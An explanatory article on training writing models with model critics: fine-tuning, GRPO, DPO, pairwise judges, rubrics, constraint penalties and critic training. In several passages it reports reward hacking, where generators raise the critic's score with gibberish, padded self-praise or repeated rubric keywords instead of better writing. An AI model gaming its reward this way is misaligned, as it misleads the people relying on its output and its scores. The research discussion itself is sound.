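# Training writing models with model-generated critics instead of fixed human text

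## Learning from example texts and learning from a critic

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, a program picks one, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it isn't trained to answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Later training, called post-training, gets the model to write what a person asked for, and to write it well.

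Post-training can teach a model to reproduce finished texts, often written by people. It can also have the model write its own drafts, have a second model judge them, and shift the first model toward the drafts judged better. The model that learns to write is the *generator* (papers also call it the policy or the actor). A *critic* is any model whose response to a draft helps train the generator.

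### Supervised fine-tuning

Training on finished texts goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good response y, and for each pair they minimise

loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position in the response, the loss increases by the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gave to the word the human author wrote next. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a word given 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is zero only when the generator gives every word in the text a probability of 1.

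Fine-tuning on example texts uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert points out. It differs in its data and in its learning rate, which is ten to a hundred times smaller. It also leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the generator learns to answer requests rather than write them. The method is stable, takes little compute, and can work with a modest number of examples. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, this stage used about 10,000 examples, mostly by human writers. Training recipes that later add a critic normally still start with this stage.

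The loss penalizes a wrong name and a harmless synonym equally if the generator gave them the same probability, though a reader would forgive only the synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of training on people's preferences, lists this among the ways in which matching human text differs from writing well. It also lists the pull toward mediocrity. To lower the loss, the generator must spread its probability over all the examples, including weak ones, so a generator trained on a mixture of good and indifferent essays learns to write the mixture. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

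Developers can keep only the best texts in the collection, which raises the average quality but still gives the generator no examples of what to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), treats supervised fine-tuning as reward-based learning with every failure removed. Removing the failures keeps training stable, since pushing probabilities down without limit can wreck a model. It also keeps the generator close to whatever produced the examples, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new ones.

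During fine-tuning, the generator always predicts the next word of a text written by a competent person, but in use it continues its own text. If it writes a clumsy passage in the second paragraph, it has to continue from a kind of text that the examples didn't include. It hasn't been trained to recover, because fine-tuning never involved evaluating its own drafts.

The models in the summarization study learned from people's choices between summaries, and the study's labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. Training a generator only to imitate those human-written summaries does not push it to surpass them. The texts came from Reddit, though, so the human standard was well below professional prose.

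### The critic loop

The training loop in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is simple enough to serve as the standard case. For each prompt, the generator, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses. The critic, GPT-4o-mini, scores each response. The training algorithm then makes the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated generator responds to the next prompt, so the critic always scores the generator's current writing.

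Their prompts come from medicine and science. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, run the same kind of loop, also with 16 drafts per prompt, on story continuations, sections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles. They use expert human writing to adjust the critic's scoring standard, not as text for the generator to copy word by word.

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise. A *judge* is a critic that gives a score or picks a winner, while a *critique* is written feedback on what is weak in a draft and how to change it. A judge may use a *rubric*, an explicit list of criteria. It may be an ordinary language model instructed to grade, or a *reward model*, which has learned from many recorded preferences to output a score. A *preference pair* is two texts for the same prompt, with the better one marked. A *frozen judge* is one whose parameters stay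 fixed while the generator trains, such as the GPT-4o-mini judge that Gunjal and colleagues use.

Lambert writes that fine-tuning updates a model token by token toward one specific response, while preference-based training uses whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. A generator trained with a critic learns from its own drafts, including the bad ones. The results then depend on the critic, and the generator can learn to raise the reward without improving the writing, which is called reward hacking.

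### Writing has no answer key

In mathematics and programming, developers often need no critic, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against unit tests, and return pass or fail. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on post-training, assigns worked examples to form, a learned judge to taste, and a program to any result that can be checked. Good writing is mostly a matter of taste, so in this scheme a learned judge would usually evaluate it.

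Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, give two reasons why a program cannot easily judge open-ended writing. Many different responses can satisfy the same prompt, and a response can be good in one respect but bad in another, such as fluent but incomplete, or creative but unfaithful to the request. Two good openings to the same story may not share a sentence, so a program that scored one by how closely it matched the other would wrongly fail it. A program can still check length or required words, but a dull story can pass those checks as easily as a good one.

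Gunjal and colleagues show that a checkable task is a special case of scoring against a list of criteria, in which the list has one entry and a program can score it as 0 or 1. Writing needs more criteria and a reader to judge them. In the critic loop, a model replaces the reader, so the reward is an estimate of quality and has its own errors.

### Turning scores into an update

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm that many of these loops use. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. The generator writes a group of drafts for one prompt, the judge gives draft i the reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes that draft's *advantage*:

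Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a judge gives four drafts of a story the scores 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the population standard deviation is 0.71. Each draft's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in a draft is assigned that draft's advantage. The update therefore makes each token of the 8-point draft more probable in its context and each token of the 6-point draft less probable, while the two 7-point drafts contribute nothing. Even a good sentence in the 6-point draft becomes less probable, and training can correct this only over many groups of drafts.

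Because the formula compares drafts only within their group, a harsh judge who gives 1, 2, 2 and 3 produces the same update. The judge therefore need not be consistent across prompts, as long as it puts the drafts for each prompt in the right order with sensible gaps. If all four drafts tie, the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The division can also amplify noise. Scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 also yield −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a random difference of a tenth of a point affects the generator as much as a real difference of a full point. This is a bigger problem with judges of prose than with unit tests, which only pass or fail.

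Training usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a constant β that sets the penalty's strength. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the generator writing texts that the reward model can still score accurately, and preserves some variety in those texts.

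In older reinforcement learning, a "critic" is an extra network that predicts how much reward to expect. Verma, like many others, calls GRPO "critic-free" because it uses the group's average instead of that network. GRPO still needs something to score the drafts, which is a critic in the sense used here.

The DeepSeek researchers also expressed supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and several other methods as versions of one formula. Each method takes some texts, finds the parameter change that would make every token of a text more probable, and multiplies that change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the texts come from the current generator and the coefficient can be negative.

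The researchers then compared the methods on a small mathematics model. One version sampled solutions from the initial model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those. Another did the same with fresh solutions from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later. GRPO, which also makes poor solutions less likely, did better still. This is decent evidence that a model gains from training on its current drafts and from seeing bad ones, though it comes from a field with known right answers. Reinforcement learning improved the answer that the model gave most often, but not the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. The researchers inferred that training had made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, and had not added new ability. If the same is true of writing,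 a critic mainly helps a generator produce its best work more often.

### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to write an excellent one themselves, and much of the field grew out of that fact. To turn choices into scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each text y has a hidden score r(y), and that for a given prompt

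P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(y⁺) / (exp r(y⁺) + exp r(y⁻)) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Texts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any text's chance of winning.

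To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. They then minimise −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over preference pairs, where y⁺ is the text that won and y⁻ the one that lost. The loss shrinks as the winners' scores rise relative to the losers'. The trained model can score any new draft, and GRPO or a similar algorithm can train the generator on those scores.

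DPO, direct preference optimization, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen starting model, π₀. Mathematics gives the ideal generator π for that goal: it multiplies the starting probability of each text by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the equation says that the reward of a text equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both texts in a pair share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), which says how much more probable the text has become since training began. The loss for one pair is then

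loss = −log σ( β log ρ(y⁺) − β log ρ(y⁻) )

The generator should raise the probability of the preferred text, relative to its starting value, by more than it raises that of the rejected text. At the first step, the ratio of current to starting probability is 1 for both texts, and the loss is 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down. The push is strong when the generator still ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks to almost nothing once the generator ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the generator could degenerate.

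DPO needs no scoring during training, which makes it much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. But basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which resemble the generator's writing less and less as the generator changes. Kim and colleagues address this by creating new pairs in rounds. In each round, the current generator writes a draft and revises it after a critique. If the revision is better, it becomes the preferred text in a new pair, and the draft becomes the rejected one.

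### From human preferences to model critics

Lambert traces the modern method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of Atari play. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019 and to summarization in 2020. InstructGPT made it the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of that year. Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers soon let models supply some of them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, a language model compares responses against written principles, so for those comparisons people supply the principles but not the individual verdicts. *Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, uses a single model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it.

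Self-Refine involves no training. The same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the model's context, and the cycle runs at most four times. Madaan and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with the leading OpenAI models of early 2023 and found an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies scored 74.6% on preference, against 25.4% for its first attempts. GPT-4 itself made some of the preference judgments, and it agreed with people only moderately well, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain. Most of the gain usually came in the first rounds.

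ChatGPT's revisions scored higher when the feedback was more specific. When rewriting a passage to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with feedback that named specific phrases and changes, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 when it revised without feedback. On two other tasks, the order was the same but the gaps were only a few points.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. The models could not find their own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. The models could revise their answers, but they lacked a critic that could tell a bad draft from a good one.

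## Turning a critic's opinion into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each draft, but an opinion about prose is seldom a single number. A judge may have an overall impression, prefer one draft to another, or notice that a story ignores half of the request. Developers have to decide what to show the judge, what to ask it, and how to turn its answer into a number. Those decisions determine the cost of training and which kinds of bad writing can earn a high reward.

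### A single score

The simplest judge reads the prompt and one draft and returns a rating, so a group of 16 drafts needs 16 short judgements. Gunjal and colleagues trained a baseline with ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which scored each response from 1 to 10. A program then rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1. A reward model does the same job faster because it writes no text.

Ratings on a ten-point scale are coarse, though, and many drafts in a group tie because they come from the same model and answer the same prompt. A reward model avoids ties by returning decimals, but GRPO then magnifies the small differences between scores. Giving the judge a reference answer helps, but a short story doesn't have one. When Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge a reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7% instead of 23.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

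A single score also hides how the judge weighed one quality against another. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with a certain letter and has at most 15 words. A slogan that met both requirements scored 8.9 and one that broke them scored 9.0, so training would favour the second. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on such scores alone, using a reward model that had learned from 200,000 human choices. The reward rose higher than under any other method they tried, but the average response grew past 1,400 tokens, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word counts, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

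### Comparing drafts

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced ratings of single drafts with comparisons. Its judge receives a writing request, usually in Chinese, and two drafts. It writes principles that suit the request, criticises both drafts against them, and then scores each from 0 to 10. The generator's reward depends only on which draft scores higher.

To train the judge, the team selected about 10,000 clear-cut pairs from 30,000 human preferences about writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample critiques for 1,000 of them, seeing each pair in both orders. It showed position bias, scoring whichever draft came first higher about 60% of the time, so the team kept only the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the human choice in both orders. They fine-tuned the judge on the critiques of those pairs, then used GRPO to reward it for choosing the draft that people had preferred.

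During its training, the generator writes a group of drafts for each prompt, for instance 16, and a program picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares each of the others with the reference. A draft gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and this number serves directly as the advantage of every token in the draft. Because the reference always comes from the current group, the standard rises as the generator improves. Jia and colleagues had considered reusing the best draft from an earlier round, but the generator soon began writing better ones. They call the algorithm bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO).

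Suppose a group has four drafts whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. If the program picks B as the reference, A gets +1 while C and D get −1. If it picks C, both A and B get +1. Over many draws, B is compared with A a third of the time and with a weaker draft two thirds of the time, so its reward averages +1/3. By the same calculation, A, C and D average +1, −1/3 and −1. A random reference therefore gives a noisy estimate of each draft's rank, centred on zero. The estimate is worst when the reference is unusually good or bad, since nearly every draft then gets the same reward. BRPO discards such prompts. With 16 drafts, it drops any group whose rewards sum to more than 9 or less than −9.

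Using a random reference also saves computation. Comparing every pair among G drafts takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements, or 120 for 16 drafts. Comparing one randomly chosen draft with each of the others takes only 15. Showing each pair in both orders to cancel position bias doubles these counts. *Tournament Style RL*, a 2026 conference paper, instead ranks a small set of reference answers before training and scores new answers by comparing them with that set. The number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the number of drafts, but a generator that learned to beat every reference would presumably stop learning from them.

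By the usual measure, agreement with human preferences, the judge in Writing-Zero was poor. On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, it picked the text people preferred 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. An ordinary reward model trained on all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Yet the generator trained on the reward model's scores soon began producing gibberish, while Writing-Zero, trained on the judge's comparisons, kept improving. On an in-house test, Writing-Zero scored 3.84 and the other generator 2.83. On WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a model, the other generator scored higher despite the gibberish, 8.87 against 8.29. It also padded its work with explanations of how well it had met the request, which were about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's.

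Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the algorithm, so their experiment doesn't show which change made the difference, or whether comparisons are harder to game than scores. The evidence from human raters is also weaker. The team applied both methods to a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and raters compared the results on 166 prompts. The comparison-trained version was better than the fine-tuned starting model 47 times and worse 13 times, with 106 ties. It was better than the score-trained version 28 times and worse 18 times, with 120 ties, a gap that chance could easily produce.

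### Reasoning before choosing

The judge in Writing-Zero writes a critique before it scores. Li, Lei and colleagues later tested more directly whether such reasoning helps. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), they trained a judge to compare two candidate continuations of a story. Given the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part, the judge analyses both candidates for coherence, originality, emotional effect and fidelity to the outline, then picks the better one.

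Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs for the project without giving reasons. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasons, and kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever order the pair was shown in. They fine-tuned the judge on these analyses. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, where Gemini had been wrong or inconsistent, and on extra pairs where several strong models agreed. The judge received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers counted one and a half times, and confident correct answers counted half.

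On a test set of 500 pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. A reward model of the same size that output only a number agreed 54.1% of the time, less than a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which reached 64.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training for the task, reached 62.0% and 60.0%.

These results differ from those of Writing-Zero, where the plain reward model was more accurate than the reasoning judge. The amount of data may explain the difference. Writing-Zero trained its plain model on 200,000 pairs and its reasoning judge on about 10,000. A reasoning judge plausibly needs fewer labels because it can use what a language model has already learned about stories, while a plain reward model has to learn taste from the labels.

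To train the generator, Li and colleagues adopted the random reference from Writing-Zero. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained generator's stories to those of the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they preferred the trained generator in 59.1% and Gemini in 25.4%. The most useful comparison is with a version that differed only in taking its reward from the plain reward model. The full version beat it 62.7% of the time. Li and colleagues credit the judge's rich feedback, but the generator receives only +1 or −1, so the judge's reasoning can only have helped by making the verdicts better.

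By the end of training, the judges wrote roughly 1,500 to 2,500 tokens of analysis per comparison, so judging a group of 16 drafts would take between 22,500 and 37,500 tokens. Even with this analysis, the best judge disagreed with the screenwriters on nearly a third of the pairs.

### Rubrics

A reasoning judge decides what matters in a story each time it evaluates one, whereas a rubric specifies this in advance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows terms from education to describe rubrics. An analytic rubric scores several qualities on a scale, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into statements that are true or false of a draft.

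Gunjal and colleagues set the pattern for training on the atomic kind. For each prompt, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then checks the criteria one by one. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the draft meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, for example as a requirement that the response avoid misinformation, so a draft earns credit for avoiding the pitfall.

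For the prompt "Write the opening of a ghost story set in a lighthouse, in at most 60 words," a rubric might have three criteria: the opening suggests something uncanny through a concrete detail (essential), it makes the lighthouse physically present (important), and its last line makes the reader want the next one (optional). The weights add up to 2.0. Suppose the generator writes four drafts.

| Draft | Uncanny detail (1.0) | Lighthouse (0.7) | Last line (0.3) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
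|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | −0.53 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | +0.53 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 | −1.31 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | +1.31 |

The update makes B and D more probable and A and C less probable. With equal weights, A, B and C would each score 0.67, and training would push all three down by the same amount. The weights reflect a judgment that a ghost story needs something uncanny more than it needs a good last line. The rubric measures only the criteria it lists, so a fifth draft that met all three in dull prose would tie with D.

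In a second variant, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit, the judge sees all the criteria and their labels at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Scoring 16 drafts this way takes 16 calls, compared with about 120 when each criterion is checked separately, since the rubrics average 7.5 items. The implicit variant also worked better overall. On HealthBench, it beat the plain 1-to-10 rating by up to a relative 31%.

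Their other tests give little support for careful weighting. The trained model scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. The content of the rubric mattered more. One generic list for every prompt did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Rubrics from a model that had seen a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference answer led to 32.0%, which is a problem for creative writing because it seldom has one.

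### A rubric for each writing task

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) builds its rubrics from the writing request alone. The language model Qwen3-32B first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges overlapping ones, so that the same quality doesn't count twice in the reward under different names, and keeps 5 to 8. Finally, in a separate call for each remaining quality, the model describes 5 to 8 levels of performance, each worth two consecutive scores. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the text explains the connection. Each prompt's rubric takes seven to ten calls to build, but training reuses it for every draft.

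The reward is the number of points a draft earns divided by the number available. A quality with eight levels therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one with five, whether or not it matters more to a reader.

Unusually, the generator receives the rubric before it writes. When someone uses the finished system, a small model called RubricGen-4B writes a rubric from the request and adds it to the prompt. Other projects go further and train the rubrics themselves. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, another 2026 conference paper, combines criteria introduced in stages with comparisons between drafts.

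The 4-billion-parameter version of Writer-R1 scored 0.863 on WritingBench, against 0.681 for the model it started from. Four human experts, who didn't know which system had written each text, also rated it higher, at 0.708 against 0.546. But fine-tuning with the rubric in the prompt had already raised the WritingBench score to 0.816, so reinforcement learning added only 0.047 of the 0.182 gain. The benefit of fine-tuning with rubrics depended heavily on how they were produced. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in a single call, fine-tuning reached only 0.719, no better than the 0.725 it reached without rubrics.

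Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, see graded levels like these as a compromise between yes-or-no items, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number. They also describe how a generator can satisfy a rubric's wording but miss its intent, for example by padding a text to look complete or by repeating the rubric's keywords. Showing the generator its rubric would seem to make keyword repetition easier.

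### Constraints that good prose cannot outweigh

The lighthouse prompt set a limit of 60 words, but the rubric above has no criterion for it. If draft D is 75 words long, adding length as a fourth criterion with a weight of 0.3 would only bring D level with B, at 2.0 points out of 2.3. With any weighted sum, a draft can make up for a broken constraint by scoring well enough on the other criteria.

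RLMR closes this loophole. A second model lists the constraints stated in the prompt and checks each one, and a draft passes only if it meets them all. The method then subtracts a penalty δ from the reward of every failing draft before it computes the advantages. The penalty must be large enough to put the best failing draft at least a margin γ below the new group average. With n drafts, k of them failing, R the sum of the original rewards and r* the highest reward among the failing drafts, this requires

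δ ≥ (n·r* + n·γ − R) / (n − k)

For the lighthouse drafts, n is 4, k is 1, r* is 1.00 and R is 3.00. With γ set to 0.10, the smallest penalty is (4.00 + 0.40 − 3.00) / 3, or 0.47. Draft D drops to 0.53 and the group average falls from 0.75 to 0.63, so D now has a negative advantage. Draft A, at 0.65, is now slightly above the average. If every draft fails, the denominator is zero and no penalty can work, so RLMR discards the group.

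Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with simpler rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Rewarding constraints alone raised the model's score on ComplexBench, a test of requests with several combined requirements, from 74.8% to 83.9%, but lowered its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 5.73. A plain average of the writing score and the constraint check gave 7.13 for writing and 73.9% for constraints. (LongWriter-Zero, a system for very long texts, similarly averages separate signals for length, quality and format.) RLMR reached 7.93 and 79.0%. Without its filter, which removes groups that provide little training signal, it scored 7.34 and 77.8%. The penalty seems to account for most of the improvement in following constraints, and the filter for most of the improvement in writing. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, RLMR won 33.5% of comparisons with the plain average and 45.5% of those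 with the writing score alone; the rest were losses or ties.

Under a 60-word limit, the method treats a draft of 61 words exactly like one of 600. That suits a slogan that has to fit on a label, but for a story it may penalize the best draft in the group for being one word too long. A single wrong "fail" from the checker also turns a good draft into an example of what to avoid.

### Judges and long lists of rules

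Rubrics depend on the judge applying each criterion the same way whatever else is on the list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Six judge models decided whether the AI's replies broke each rule, once with that rule alone and once with all 57 in view. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full list.

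In one conversation, the AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the whole set of rules. Many of the largest shifts of this kind involved style rules, including "Be concise and conversational", "Be creative" and "Be warm", which resemble the criteria in a writing rubric.

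The verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that rise is expected because more rules give more chances for a contradiction. If a judge's verdict on each rule changed 2% of the time, regardless of the list's length, and one change were enough to cause a contradiction, the rate would be 4% with two rules and 68% with 57. So the rise alone doesn't show that each added rule makes a judge more lenient about the others. The rule-by-rule comparison does show that judges are more lenient when given all 57 rules, but not which verdict is right, since a judge given a single rule may be too strict.

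Compared with a plain instruction, requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced contradictions for three judges but increased them for two. Training one judge for consistency cut its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the improved sets stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply.

With a long rubric, the danger is that the critic is more lenient on some criteria than on others. A uniform rise in scores makes no difference to GRPO, but a criterion that nearly every draft passes no longer separates good drafts from bad ones, so it effectively drops out of the reward, whatever its weight. Warmth, creativity and concision might be among the first criteria to drop out. Checking each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, but a 30-item rubric would then need 480 calls for a group of 16 drafts.

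The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use are much shorter, typically five to eight items. Showing the judge every criterion at once trained better models than checking each one separately, so a more consistent judge does not necessarily produce a better model. Liao and colleagues at Princeton trained judges but no generators, so their work does not settle whether more consistent judges help in training. A developer who wants a long rubric can still use separate calls for the few criteria that a draft must not fail, and let the judge weigh the rest together.

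## Training the critic by whether its advice improves the draft

A rubric score of 0.65 ranks a draft below one that scored 0.85, but it doesn't explain how to improve the draft. Under GRPO, the generator has to find the improvement by chance in one of its other drafts. With a written critique, it can try a specific repair immediately. Developers then have to train a model to write good critiques, which, like drafts, have no single correct answer to check against. A judge could rate each critique on its own merits, or the generator could use the critique to revise its draft and the critic's reward could depend on the revision.

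### Rewarding the critic for the revision

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to improve the answers of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger that they could use but not retrain. GPT-3 answered, the critic commented, and GPT-3 answered again with the comment in its prompt. For summaries and plans for everyday tasks, the critic's reward was the overlap in wording between the new answer and a reference answer. Human text therefore still defined a good result, although neither model copied it word by word.

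Another of their tasks was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. Advice from a critic that had only imitated example critiques lowered this to 38.9%. Those examples described errors that a program had planted, which were not necessarily the errors GPT-3 made. Training the critic with reinforcement learning on GPT-3's actual revisions raised the figure to 66.1%. But GPT-3 reached 65.9% with the fixed request "Improve the answer.", so on this task the trained critic added almost nothing to a plain second attempt. With correct critiques, GPT-3 reached 75.9%, so it could have used better advice. A meaningless critique would have earned the full reward if it had made GPT-3 revise well, though Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of such critiques.

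*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to programming, where unit tests can check the revision. In its method, CTRL, the critic writes several critiques of one program, and the generator revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO compares the critiques within the group. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, one revision with the trained critic raised the share of solved problems from 7.88% to 11.76%. Critiques from the same model before training gave 8.36%, and critiques from GPT-4o gave 10.67%.

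### Why a better revision is not enough

Essays can't be checked with unit tests, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to measure whether a critique improves the draft. The generator writes five revisions for each critique. The judge compares each revision with the draft in both orders, giving 1 if the revision wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, and the critic's reward is the average of the ten scores. Across five tasks, including dialogue and summarization, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter critic's score from 75.8 to 84.3 out of 100 on a similar measure with GPT-4 as the judge. A version trained instead to write critiques that a judge preferred scored 72.9.

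People's opinions of critiques also poorly predicted the critiques' effect on revisions. In a human evaluation of 200 responses, the critic trained on revisions wrote critiques that beat those of an untrained 70-billion-parameter critic by 50.5 percentage points and those of the critic trained on critique preferences by 8.5 points. When people compared the resulting revisions, its lead over each was about 20 points.

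Rewarding the critic for the revision makes its reward depend partly on the generator. A capable generator may improve a draft without following the critique, and a sound critique may earn nothing because the generator can't carry it out. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in school mathematics. When they rewarded the critic for correct final answers, it became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. When they gave most of the reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, it suggested changes that made correct answers wrong. Each reward made the critic better at recognizing one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognizing the other.

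Their remedy was to train the critic first to judge whether a draft was correct, and to keep part of that reward when they began rewarding it for the revisions its advice produced. This works because a program can check the critic's verdict on a mathematical answer, but another judge would have to check its verdict on a short story.

### The same advice for different generators

Kim and colleagues argue that a critique's value depends on the model that acts on it. They tested this on 1,000 requests from WritingBench, which covers business reports, legal documents, teaching materials and fiction. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for grading, scores the text from 1 to 10 on each. Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *WritingBench* that this kind of grading agrees with human judgments 83% of the time.

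In some comparisons, Kim and colleagues kept the draft and the generator fixed and replaced a small critic with a larger one. In others, they kept the draft and the critique fixed and had a larger model write the revision. A judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision, then separately rated how closely the revision followed the critique. These are four of their nine comparisons, with all differences on a ten-point scale.

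| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from Qwen 8B to 32B, Qwen 8B revising | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic from Llama 8B to 70B, Llama 8B revising | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Reviser from Qwen 8B to 32B, same critique | same | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Reviser from Llama 8B to 70B, same critique | same | +1.094 | +0.322 |

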